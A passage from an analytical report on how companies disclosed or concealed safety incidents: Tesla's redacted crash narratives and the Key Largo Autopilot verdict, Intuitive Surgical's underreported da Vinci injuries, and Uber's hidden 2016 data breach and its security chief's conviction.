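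The legal basis for the redactions is an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Tesla cited it in March 2026 in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), which covered data on eight crashes. Under NHTSA's general procedure, a company that answers an information request gives the agency a complete version, a public version with the confidential parts blacked out, and its reasons for claiming confidentiality. In August 2025 Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire response in another investigation, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version was available.

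NHTSA still receives the full narrative of each crash, so Fortune's (2026) statement that these provisions let Tesla report a crash and leave out the narrative is true only of the public copy. The redactions keep the narrative from buyers, researchers, reporters and anyone injured in a similar crash. They can recover some of the missing information from the public data, which still gives the city, month, vehicle model, road type, speed before the crash and time of day. Lambert has been using these details to match reports to fatal crashes that local newspapers had covered as ordinary accidents.

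Other companies with advanced systems publish their crash accounts, though Tesla may have more to protect than rivals with simpler software. Tesla also redacted the crash narratives for the robotaxi service it launched in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (February 2026) reported that Tesla was the only driverless-car operator to redact its narratives completely, while Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro published detailed ones.

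According to Electrek, Tesla refiled its older robotaxi reports in May 2026 without the confidentiality mark, which made public the narratives of all 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026. At least two happened while a remote human operator was driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In one, the operator sped up, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence. Without the narrative, a reader would probably have blamed the self-driving software.

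*Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) noted that Tesla's reasons for the change are unclear. Critics had complained about the redactions for months, but there is no evidence that NHTSA ordered Tesla to lift them. Tesla released only the robotaxi narratives. In September 2026, Lambert found that it was still redacting its Autopilot and FSD narratives, which make up the great majority of its reports.

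### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

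Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot was defective because it worked on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep drivers attentive and did not brake for obstacles outside the car's lane. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla blamed McGee alone because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise-control braking, and because he had received several alerts in the 75 seconds before the crash. Tesla also said that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

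Tesla had said it could not find data from the crash, but the plaintiffs' side extracted data from the car's onboard computer. Their lawyer used it to make an augmented video of the crash, according to a Bloomberg journalist on a podcast whose transcript Tesla (2025) attached to its post-trial motion. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the jury that Tesla had engaged in a cover-up, and called three witnesses to testify only about its handling of the data.

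Tesla denies this. It says the plaintiffs' own experts confirmed that the relevant data was never deleted or corrupted and had given them a great deal of useful information. This answers the charge of destroying evidence better than the charge of concealing it, because a company can say it cannot find data that is still on a computer.

The cover-up remains an allegation. According to Tesla's motion, Judge Beth Bloom rejected the most serious form of it, that Tesla had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and found that the plaintiffs had suffered no prejudice. This is the losing party's summary of the rulings, but Tesla was addressing the judge who made them and had little to gain from misstating them.

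### What the jury awarded, and why

The jury reached its verdict on 1 August 2025 (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025). It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million and held Tesla 33 percent responsible, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. Of that, $19.5 million was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, and this was 82 percent of what Tesla owed.

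Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said on the Bloomberg podcast four days after the verdict that she thought jurors had awarded punitive damages because Tesla had covered up much of the data. Tesla cited her remark in its motion because, if she was right, the jury had punished the company for conduct that Judge Bloom had ruled could not support punitive damages. Bloom had made that ruling after the jury heard the evidence, reasoning that nothing Tesla did after the crash could have caused the injuries. She still let the lawyers argue that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects, and she refused Tesla's request for a corrective instruction or a mistrial.

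Cummings was a witness for one side and was guessing at the jurors' reasoning. Tesla has a motive to agree with her, since an improper influence on the jury is grounds for a new trial. The jury had other reasons to be angry. It heard about earlier Autopilot crashes and optimistic claims by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. In closing, the plaintiffs' lawyers put Tesla's net worth at roughly $77 billion and called $236 million a rounding error. The data dispute could plausibly have made jurors trust Tesla less, but no evidence shows how much of the award, if any, resulted from it.

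### The appeal

Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). Accepting it would have saved about $183 million and kept the data dispute out of a public trial. In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it.

Tesla has since appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. One of its better arguments rests on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 ruling in which a Florida appeals court refused to let a plaintiff seek punitive damages over a similar Autopilot crash. The court relied on Tesla's compliance with industry standards and its repeated warnings to drivers. Bloom thought the evidence in the Key Largo case was stronger because it addressed what Tesla knew about the dangers and whether the company could have fixed them.

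The other main argument is about arithmetic. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory award. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which would permit up to $387 million. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argue that only Tesla's own share should count. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment reversed or the punitive award cut, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the compensatory award stands, the main possibilities are:

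| Outcome on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Total cost to Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| The court upholds the award | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| The cap applies to Tesla's share only | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages may only equal Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| Florida law allows none | $0 | $42.6 million |

The court could also order a new trial or rule that Tesla owes nothing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending on a page whose latest update is from 9 July 2026.

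### The verdict and the regulator's penalties

The judgment is about 160 times the $1.5 million that Cruise paid NHTSA over its incomplete crash reports. The punitive part alone exceeds the $139 million ceiling on penalties for a related series of violations. Tesla compares the punitive part with the basic federal penalty of $21,000 for a single defective vehicle, a ratio of more than 9,500 to 1.

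But the verdict is a poor measure of the penalty for incomplete disclosure. Tesla lost over a defective design and inadequate warnings, and the judge excluded the data dispute as a basis for punishment. Tesla has so far paid no known penalty for the late reports. The judgment is also small for a company of Tesla's size, at about 0.3 percent of the net worth that the plaintiffs' lawyers cited. According to Fintool, Tesla's securities filings record only an "immaterial accrual" for the case, meaning the company has set aside a sum too small to matter to investors.

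Tesla has changed its reporting in two ways. It says it repaired its data collection, and it released the robotaxi narratives. The verdict is unlikely to have prompted the repair, because Tesla had already told NHTSA about it when the inquiry opened, less than three weeks after the verdict. Tesla released the narratives nine months later, without explanation. There is no sign that it has changed how it preserves or hands over crash data in lawsuits.

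The case may have given Tesla a reason to keep its other crash narratives private. To justify punitive damages, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla knew of dozens of similar crashes because it had reported them to NHTSA. Detailed public narratives would make it easier for future plaintiffs to show that earlier crashes were similar to theirs, so large verdicts over crashes can make candid reporting more expensive.

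## Intuitive Surgical: unreported injuries from a surgical robot

Intuitive Surgical makes the da Vinci, a robot that hospitals use for keyhole operations such as removing a womb or a prostate. The robot is controlled by a surgeon, not autonomous. The surgeon sits at a console a few feet from the patient and uses hand controls and pedals, and the robot turns those movements into smaller movements of instruments inside the body.

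In September 2012, Intuitive Surgical changed how it reported problems to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. The number of reports more than doubled the next year. The FDA publishes a description of each event, the part that Tesla redacts, so outsiders could study what had changed. The FDA also sent Intuitive a warning letter in July 2013, but the increase came before the letter and so can't be credited to it.

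### How an injury gets into the database

A hospital that learns that a device may have contributed to a serious injury must tell the manufacturer, which then has 30 calendar days to report the injury to the FDA. According to the *Second Amended Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2017), which investors filed against Intuitive, the rule covers information "from any source", so a lawsuit or a newspaper story can also start the 30-day period. Manufacturers must also report deaths, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. If a cable snaps and harms nobody, for example, the company has to judge whether another break would be likely to do so.

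The FDA puts the reports in a public database called MAUDE. Each entry gives the date of the event, the date of the report, a category (death, injury, malfunction or other) and a written account. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) found that manufacturers and distributors had filed about 98 percent of the reports on surgical robots. Only 519 hospitals reported any device incident to the FDA in 2007, down from 823 in 2003, according to a Bloomberg investigation in Claims Journal.

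Under a separate rule, a company that repairs or relabels a device to reduce a health risk must tell the FDA within ten working days. The warning letter was mainly about this rule.

### Matching lawsuits to the database

In *Underreporting of Robotic Surgery Complications* (2013), Michol Cooper and three colleagues looked for injuries that should have been in the database. They started with 245 da Vinci reports from January 2000 to August 2012, covering 71 deaths and 174 nonfatal injuries, according to KFF Health News' *As Robot-Assisted Surgery Expands, Are Patients And Providers Getting Enough Information?* They then searched court records and press coverage for operations that had gone wrong and checked whether each had a matching report.

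Eight cases were inadequately reported, and five of those had no report. Of the other three, one was reported 930 days after the surgery and another after 292 days, according to Lowes (2013), in *Complications of Robotic Surgery Underreported*. The 292-day report and the third one reached the FDA only after the press had covered the patient's death. According to the investors' complaint, one report disputed the death and acknowledged only nerve damage.

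According to the complaint, the legal databases contained 70 events, so about one in nine was reported late, incorrectly or not at all. The sample is small, and these cases should have been among the best reported, because a manufacturer learns of an injury when it is sued. The researchers could not check injuries to patients who never sued or spoke to a reporter, so the true share was probably higher.

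Intuitive replied that it can only report events after it becomes aware of them. This is a fair point about some of the missing cases, since a hospital may never have told the company. But it does not explain why one death went unreported, because according to the complaint, an Intuitive representative witnessed that death in the operating room.

### The order of events

The FDA began examining reports about the da Vinci in 2011, after it noticed problems in some of them. That October, Intuitive sent hospitals three letters about using the robot safely. One was about the tip cover, a rubber sleeve that insulates a pair of electrified scissors. Current could escape through cracks in the sleeve and burn the patient, and Intuitive had received 134 complaints about it. The company did not tell the FDA about any of the letters.

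In September 2012 Intuitive began to report more malfunctions, most commonly broken instrument cables. It also moved some events from the "other" category to "serious injury". Intuitive Surgical (2013) explained both changes six months later. By the investors' count, reports of deaths and injuries began to climb in November 2012.

The rise led the FDA to inquire further, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Investigates Adverse Events Reported With Da Vinci Robot* (2013). In January 2013 the agency began surveying surgeons directly, which gave it a source of information other than the manufacturer. Only 11 took part. They said the robot led to fewer complications and faster recoveries, but also described its arms colliding or missing their targets.

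FDA staff inspected Intuitive's headquarters from 1 April to 30 May 2013. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013), dated 16 July, lists four fixes that Intuitive had failed to report: the three letters of October 2011 and a new manual from January 2013, which warned against using the robot for throat surgery on children. Intuitive reported all four in April 2013, during the inspection. Its report on thyroid surgery, a use the FDA had not cleared, listed no related incident reports, but the inspector found five.

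The letter cites only the unreported fixes and a gap in the company's design records, which did not adequately address surgeons' habit of cleaning instruments inside the patient. But some accounts also describe it as a reprimand for unreported injuries.

The letter came ten months after Intuitive changed its reporting, so it can't have caused the change, but the FDA's earlier scrutiny might have. Intuitive said it had "self-identified the reporting issue" and notified the agency. The investors alleged that the FDA had met the company in September 2012 and left it with "no choice". A federal court repeated this allegation in *In re Intuitive Surgical Securities Litigation* (2014), but at that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Both versions could be partly right, since the FDA had been looking at the reports for about a year,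 which gave Intuitive a good reason to look at them too.

### How far reports rose

Alemzadeh and colleagues collected 10,624 reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. They give separate figures for 2013, so subtracting those gives the total for 2000 to 2012. The table leaves out 1,028 reports that were categorized as "other" or had no category.

| Reports the FDA received | 2000–2012 | 2013 |
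|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 86 | 58 |
| Injuries | 453 | 938 |
| Malfunctions | 3,937 | 4,124 |

In one year the FDA received more malfunction reports than in the previous thirteen years combined, and twice as many injury reports. The Japan Times' *Robot surgery gripes double* (2013) gives the agency's count as 1,595 reports for 2012 and 3,697 for 2013 up to 3 November. The daily rate in 2013 was about 2.8 times the 2012 rate. The 2012 figure includes some months under the new practice, so a comparison with the twelve months before September 2012 would probably show a larger increase.

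### Four explanations for the rise

Growth in the number of operations explains little of the increase in reports. Surgeons performed 18 percent more robotic operations worldwide in the first nine months of 2013 than in the same period of 2012. At the 2012 reporting rate, an 18 percent rise in operations would have produced about 1,900 reports in a full year.

William Maisel, an FDA official, suggested that media attention and recalls might have contributed to the rise in reports. The dates make this a poor explanation for how the rise began. The earliest critical report that Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015) cite in a preprint of their study came from Citron Research, a short-seller, on 19 December 2012. Bloomberg reported the FDA's survey at the end of February 2013. Reports of deaths and injuries were already climbing by then, though the publicity may well have prompted more complaints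 later that year.

The new reporting practice best explains the malfunction reports, which made up about four-fifths of the 2013 reports in the table. Alemzadeh and colleagues found a sudden increase in reports of broken instruments after the middle of 2012 and named the new practice as a possible cause. Moving events from "other" to "serious injury" could not affect the total number of reports, but it made the robot look more dangerous. One analyst estimated that this almost doubled the number of reported serious injuries for 2012, to 131.

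Legal claims probably explain much of the rise in injury reports. In late 2012 Intuitive's lawyers began signing tolling agreements with injured patients. These agreements pause the deadline for suing during negotiations. They covered 193 claims at the end of 2012 and 2,248 by late June 2013. Intuitive could learn of an injury from a claim and then have a duty to report it. In August 2013 the FDA received more than 100 reports of deaths and injuries, and Intuitive had labelled over 70 of them as part of a legal mediation effort, according to the complaint.

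The dates of the operations also suggest that most of the 996 death and injury reports the FDA received in 2013 probably concerned earlier operations. Alemzadeh and colleagues sorted deaths and injuries by the year in which they happened and found that the rate had stayed fairly steady since 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 operations. American hospitals performed more than 350,000 robotic operations in 2012, so that rate implies roughly 300 deaths and injuries a year. How many of the reports came from lawyers is less clear. Alemzadeh and colleagues attributed only 40 reports over all 14 years to legal disputes or published articles, fewer than the investors counted in a single month.

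The steady rate also supports Intuitive's claim that the robot had not become more dangerous. But the data stop in December 2013, and reports of some injuries from 2012 and 2013 would have reached the FDA after that.

Intuitive may not have known about many of the old injuries until a lawyer wrote to it, so the investors went too far when they concluded from the rise that it "had suppressed nearly half" of all reports. The malfunctions are harder to excuse, because instruments had been breaking for years and, by its own account, Intuitive reported many more of these failures only after it had found a problem with its reporting. Even the higher numbers may be too low. Studies by individual hospitals found malfunctions in about 3 percent of robotic operations on average, while the FDA's database contains malfunction reports for about 0.5 percent, though the law would not have required a report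 for every malfunction in the hospital studies.

### What the inspection and the letter achieved

The FDA had already told Intuitive that it was violating the rules by failing to report fixes, first after an inspection in 2002 and then in a letter in 2008. The company failed to report fixes again in 2011. It submitted the overdue reports only when an inspector was at its headquarters.

The FDA did not fine Intuitive in the warning letter, but it threatened to seize products, seek a court injunction or pursue civil penalties if the company did not correct the violations promptly. It also rejected the company's first set of remedies. The FDA pointed out that two new internal procedures appeared to conflict. One required staff to review every fix with the FDA's local recall coordinator or an outside expert, while the other sent the least serious fixes to Intuitive's own head of regulatory affairs.

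The agency closed the matter on 25 April 2014 after deciding that Intuitive had addressed the violations, according to FDAnews' *FDA Closes Out Intuitive Surgical's Warning on Field Corrections*. It left later inspections to check whether the improvement would last. The letter therefore helped improve Intuitive's procedures for reporting fixes. There is less evidence on whether the company kept up its fuller reporting of injuries and malfunctions. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a review published in 2026, still treats the figures for 2000 to 2013 as the most comprehensive available.

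### Shares, claims and lawsuits

Intuitive's shares fell 11 percent on 28 February 2013, when Bloomberg reported the FDA's survey. They fell about another 16 percent in July after the company announced weak preliminary sales. On 18 July Intuitive disclosed the warning letter and cut its revenue forecast at the same time, so their effects on the share price can't be separated. ODT (2013) reported that the shares dropped 12 percent in late trading, but they closed the next day down about 7 percent. By 27 December the shares were down 23 percent for the year.

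Intuitive blamed the weak sales on hospital budgets. Analysts at Morgan Stanley doubted this and pointed to worries about the safety of robotic surgery. The main American association of obstetricians and gynaecologists also questioned its value, advising in March 2013 that robotic hysterectomy was best kept for unusual and complex cases, partly because of the cost. Hospitals would have had that reason to hesitate to buy even if Intuitive had reported every injury on time.

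Intuitive recorded charges of $82.4 million in 2014 to settle injury claims, about two weeks of revenue at the 2012 rate. This money was compensation for the injuries, which patients could have claimed even if Intuitive had reported the injuries well. The company had also been slow to tell investors about the claims. It first described the tolling agreements in a securities filing in April 2013, about six months after signing the first of them, and did not say how many there were.

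Shareholders sued, alleging that Intuitive had misled them about the robot's safety and its own compliance with FDA rules. They also alleged that three executives sold more than $70 million of shares between late October and early December 2012, after the company had changed its reporting but before the public could see the rise. The court allowed part of the case to proceed in August 2014, and the parties later proposed a settlement. In a second suit, *In re Intuitive Surgical Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a shareholder acting on the company's behalf accused directors and senior managers of knowingly failing to comply with FDA regulations. The court refused to dismiss that suit. Neither ruling decided whether the accusations were true.

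## Uber: a concealed data breach and the conviction of its security chief

Cruise, Tesla and Intuitive Surgical faced fines, warnings or lawsuits as companies, but at the ride-hailing company Uber, prosecutors charged an individual. In October 2022 a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of two felonies for hiding a data breach from the FTC. He was probably the first security executive to face criminal charges over handling a breach, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023). Uber admitted that its staff had concealed the breach, but prosecutors did not charge the company.

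### A second breach during an investigation

In 2014 a hacker found a key to Uber's cloud storage in code that an employee had accidentally published on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The key gave access to the names and licence numbers of about 50,000 drivers. Uber reported the breach, and the FTC began to investigate its data security. In April 2015 Uber hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, to lead a new security team.

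The next month the FTC sent Uber a formal demand for details of any unauthorised access to personal data since January 2014. The demand also covered any new breaches until Uber had fully complied. These details come from Uber's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, which includes a statement of facts that Uber accepted as true in July 2022.

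On 4 November 2016 Sullivan testified to the FTC under oath about how Uber stored and encrypted its data. Ten days later someone emailed him claiming to have copied Uber's database. His team confirmed the theft within about a day. The hackers had used stolen credentials to get into Uber's private GitHub pages, found another cloud key in the code there, and downloaded about 57 million unencrypted user records, including 600,000 drivers' licence numbers.

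Sullivan's team saw the problem at once. One comment in their shared log of the incident read "Joe was just deposed on this specific topic". Another, which a witness attributed to Sullivan, was that the breach "may also play very badly based on previous assertions", meaning what Uber had told the FTC. Both comments appear in a trial court order reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

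### A ransom paid as a bug bounty

The hackers wanted a six-figure sum. Uber already ran a bug bounty programme, which normally paid outside researchers no more than $10,000 for reporting security flaws. The programme's policy described using a cloud key to copy user data as "not cool". Craig Clark, a lawyer who reported to Sullivan, testified that Sullivan asked him how they could fit the breach into the programme. Clark developed a theory that Uber could treat the hackers as its employees or agents and so avoid having to disclose a breach. In December 2016 Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin without knowing who they were.

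In return, the hackers signed non-disclosure agreements. Researchers in the bounty programme could normally publicise a flaw once Uber had fixed it, but these agreements required silence about the hack. They also contained the false statement that the hackers "did not take or store any data". Clark testified that this wording was Sullivan's idea and that Sullivan kept it after Clark told him it was incorrect. Uber identified the hackers in January 2017 and had them sign again under their real names.

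Sullivan's lawyers, Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026), argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that Uber used an accepted security practice to fix a flaw and get the stolen data destroyed, and that the data spread no further. They say 31 other employees knew of the incident as it unfolded, including the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, who approved the payment.

Uber's secrecy may also have harmed another company. After the cover-up, the same hackers broke into Lynda.com, an online training company, and tried to ransom its data, according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Telling the police early might have prevented this, though Uber itself took about two months to identify the hackers.

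### What Uber told the FTC

Uber was still answering the FTC's questions. On 20 December 2016, Sullivan received draft answers stating that Uber had encrypted all new database backups since August 2014. The hackers had stolen an unencrypted backup made after that date. Sullivan replied that Uber could present "a pretty compelling narrative" to the FTC, and did not mention the breach. In April 2017 he approved a letter asking the agency to close its investigation. That August the FTC announced a proposed settlement, still unaware of the second breach.

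According to the facts Uber accepted, the lawyers who sent these documents did not know about the breach either. Swaminathan and colleagues say in their petition that two in-house lawyers knew, and that one of them managed the FTC matter. Neither account is neutral, since Uber was trying to avoid prosecution and the petition was written for Sullivan after his conviction. If the lawyer managing the FTC matter did know, Sullivan would bear less of the blame, but the statement about encryption would still be false.

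Kalanick stepped down in June 2017, and in September his successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked about the breach. Sullivan's team prepared a summary stating that the hackers had reached "potentially all rider and driver data" and still had it when they contacted Uber. In his own email to Khosrowshahi, Sullivan mentioned access to "some" data, left out the theft, and claimed that Uber had paid only after identifying the hackers. Uber investigated further, and on 21 November 2017 it fired Sullivan and another person who had led the response. It disclosed the breach to the public the same day, and also notified the affected drivers, law enforcement and regulators, including the FTC.

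### The two crimes

Sullivan's first conviction was for obstructing a proceeding before a federal agency, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury had to find that a proceeding was pending, that Sullivan knew about it, and that he intentionally and "corruptly" tried to influence, obstruct or impede it. "Corruptly" means with an improper purpose, and the legal definition includes withholding information. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, and obstruction doesn't have to be the person's main aim.

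The second count was misprision of a felony, which means actively concealing a felony that one knows someone else committed. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Prosecutors had to prove that the hackers had committed a federal felony, that Sullivan knew this, that he failed to notify the authorities, and that he did something to conceal the crime, since silence alone is not enough. The trial judge, William Orrick, held that the payment and the non-disclosure agreements were sufficient evidence of concealment.

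Both charges depended on circumstances that many concealed incidents lack. The obstruction law that prosecutors used requires a pending investigation, and misprision requires concealing a felony, which here was the hackers' crime. If an employee had exposed the same data through an honest mistake, hiding it would not have been misprision.

### The link to the FTC's investigation

In March 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld both convictions in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025). The court amended its opinion that November.

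One dispute was over whether Orrick should tell the jury that it had to find a "nexus", or link, between Sullivan's conduct and the FTC's proceeding. The idea comes from a 1995 Supreme Court case about a man who lied to an FBI agent. The Court held that the lie was too weakly connected to a grand jury to count as obstructing it, because the agent might never have testified there. The conduct had to have the "natural and probable effect" of interfering with the proceeding. Sullivan's lawyers, who wanted the instruction, argued that paying hackers through a bounty programme was similarly remote from the FTC, which had never asked about that programme.

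Orrick refused, because the Ninth Circuit had ruled in 2006 that the law on obstructing agencies did not require this extra element. During the appeal, the government changed its position and agreed that the law requires a nexus. The Ninth Circuit still found no error in the instructions. The case involved only one proceeding, and Sullivan knew about it, so a jury that found he had intentionally tried to obstruct it had, in effect, found the nexus.

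The link is clear in the false answer about encryption, which went directly to the FTC. It is less clear in the payment, which could also have been meant to protect users' data or spare Uber embarrassment. An Uber lawyer testified that Sullivan had given embarrassment as the reason. But a defendant with mixed motives can still be convicted, and the payment was only part of the evidence.

### Whose duty it was to disclose

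Sullivan also argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything, and that without one the jury should not convict him for withholding information. He accepted that Uber had to answer the FTC's formal questions.

In March 2025, the Ninth Circuit relied on another federal law, which punishes anyone who wilfully causes someone else to commit an offence. Under that law, it was enough that Uber had a duty and Sullivan caused the company to fail in it, so the court saw no need for the jury instruction he wanted. The opinion no longer contains this reasoning, but Devin's Digest's *Data breach cover up* (2025) reproduces it.

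In the amended version, the judges did not decide whether Orrick should have given the instruction. They held that leaving it out made no difference because, on the evidence in this case, the jury could not have found that Sullivan withheld information to influence the FTC without also finding that he had wilfully caused Uber to break its duty.

So the court left open whether an employee with no personal duty can commit this crime by silence alone. That open question offers little protection to an executive who keeps facts from the colleagues answering a regulator, because prosecutors can rely on the company's duty. Sullivan also argued that he had told Kalanick, but the court rejected that argument in a footnote, saying it had no support in law and did not address everything he was accused of hiding.

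### Permission after the fact

Sullivan challenged the misprision conviction by arguing that the non-disclosure agreements had retroactively authorised the hackers' access, leaving no felony to report. The Ninth Circuit held that authorisation depends on whether the hackers had permission when they entered the system. The judges reasoned that if a company could grant permission later, hackers could steal data and demand immunity along with the ransom. A company that could rewrite its terms afterwards could also turn an honest researcher into a criminal.

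Sullivan's fallback argument was that he had sincerely believed the agreements made the access legal. Clark had advised that Uber could treat the incident as a bounty if it secured the data and obtained the agreements. But the agreements left out the theft, and they would have described it accurately if they had been meant to legalise what the hackers did. Sullivan had also called the hackers "unauthorized" in his email to Khosrowshahi a year later. He had worked in a computer hacking unit as a prosecutor, so the jury could infer that he knew the hack was a felony.

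### The sentence and the last appeal

On 4 May 2023 Orrick sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine, according to the judgment reprinted in the *Appendix*. The fine was half of what Uber had paid the hackers. Prosecutors had asked for 15 months in prison, according to KTVU's *Former Uber exec sentenced for covering up data breach* (2023). A summary by the law firm Baker Botts wrongly gives the probation as three months.

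The two sides still disagree about what Orrick meant at the sentencing hearing. Swaminathan and colleagues quote him as calling the payment and the agreements "part of the ability to solve the problem" and say he rejected the government's theory of a cover-up. The government replied in Sauer, Duva and Laing's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026) that he was only observing how well the concealment had worked. It also quoted his warning that the defendant in the next similar case would go to prison, "even if the defendant had the character of Pope Francis".

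In March 2026 Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, arguing that appeals courts in other regions require juries to find a nexus. The government said the case raised only a narrow question about how one jury had been instructed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026, according to its *Order List* (2026). The conviction therefore stands, but the Court has not endorsed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning.

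### What the company faced

Uber was privately held in 2016, so it avoided the kind of penalty for misleading public shareholders that Yahoo later paid. It faced three other consequences:

- All 50 states and the District of Columbia settled with Uber for $148 million. Uber also had to adopt a plan for notifying people of breaches and accept outside assessments of its security every two years for ten years.
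- The FTC withdrew its proposed settlement and replaced it with a stricter one in 2018. Uber had to report certain future breaches to the agency, keep records of some bug bounty reports, and maintain a privacy programme for 20 years.
- Federal prosecutors in San Francisco signed a non-prosecution agreement in July 2022. Uber accepted responsibility for its employees' conduct and promised to help with the case against Sullivan. It paid no fine under the agreement.

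The settlement with the states was by far the most expensive, at 1,480 times the payment to the hackers, or about $247 for each stolen licence number. The states' case was also about the breach itself, and they required Uber to improve its security, so the settlement was not a penalty for concealment alone.

The FTC did not fine Uber. Mintz (2018), a law firm, explains that the agency cannot fine a company for a first privacy offence, only for violating an existing order. When Uber hid the breach, its first settlement with the FTC was not yet final, so there was no order to violate. Under the revised settlement, Uber could face civil penalties if it failed to report certain later breaches, so the threat properly targets only concealment.

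### Why prosecutors treated Uber and Sullivan differently

*Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, lists prosecutors' five reasons for not charging the company. New managers had investigated the breach promptly and disclosed it. Uber had spent heavily on its compliance, legal and security departments. It had accepted the stricter FTC settlement, cooperated with the criminal investigation, and settled with the states.

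The change of management probably mattered most. Khosrowshahi had no part in the concealment. Sullivan gave him a misleading account of the breach, but he disclosed it within about three months of taking over. Uber also later helped the prosecution by supplying documents and making current and former employees available for interviews.

Uber got better terms than Cruise, which had to accept a deferred criminal charge and a fine. Uber had concealed its breach for a year and paid for silence, but its new managers disclosed the breach before the authorities discovered it, and the company had already paid the states far more than Cruise paid in fines.

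This gives new managers a good reason to reveal what their predecessors hid. It gives the executives who hid it much less reason to come forward, since a company can earn leniency by dismissing them and helping to prosecute them. They may therefore have more reason to keep the secret as long as they are in charge.

### Deterrence and the fear of blame

After the jury convicted Sullivan, U.S. Attorney Stephanie Hinds said her office would not tolerate executives who concealed important information to protect their reputations. The case makes the risk more personal for executives, since a conviction stays with them. Judge Orrick's warning of prison for the next defendant may also matter more than Sullivan's sentence, although it does not bind other judges.

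Orrick received 186 letters before the sentencing, 50 of them from chief information security officers, who warned that a prison sentence would have a "chilling effect" on the industry. According to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*, many in the profession believed Uber had made Sullivan a scapegoat for decisions that Kalanick and Clark had tacitly approved. The profession was divided, though, and the letter writers were trying to help a respected colleague. Their letters are evidence of what security officers feared, but they don't show how security officers behaved afterwards.

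The fear of taking the blame for a shared decision has some basis. Kalanick knew about the breach and faced no charges, and Clark supplied the legal theory for treating the breach as a bounty. A security officer usually doesn't decide alone whether a company must report a breach, and may reasonably expect the company's lawyers to make that judgment.

But Sullivan did more than follow a group decision. He did not tell Uber's general counsel about the breach, though he told other employees that he had. He kept a false statement in the agreements, approved false claims to the FTC and misled the new chief executive. A security officer who gave all the facts to the lawyers dealing with the regulator and was then overruled would be in a much stronger position. Advice from a lawyer who reports to the security officer, as Clark did to Sullivan, offers less protection.

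The trial could also discourage record-keeping. Sullivan's lawyers say his team documented the incident meticulously, and prosecutors used the team's log to show that he had recognised the problem with the FTC. A cautious security officer might respond by reporting breaches sooner, or by writing less down. Writing less down would make concealment harder to discover and prove.

Uber disclosed the breach in November 2017, before any authority had punished it for the concealment. This suggests that the new management mattered more to the disclosure than the penalties did.

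## Yahoo, Boeing and the duty not to mislead investors

Unlike Uber when it hid its breach, Yahoo and Boeing had public shareholders, so securities law applied to what Yahoo told investors about a stolen user database and to what Boeing said after two air crashes. That law protects people who buy and sell a company's shares and bonds. Users whose data leaked and passengers' families benefit only indirectly, when they learn what happened from a statement meant for investors.

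### What counts as material

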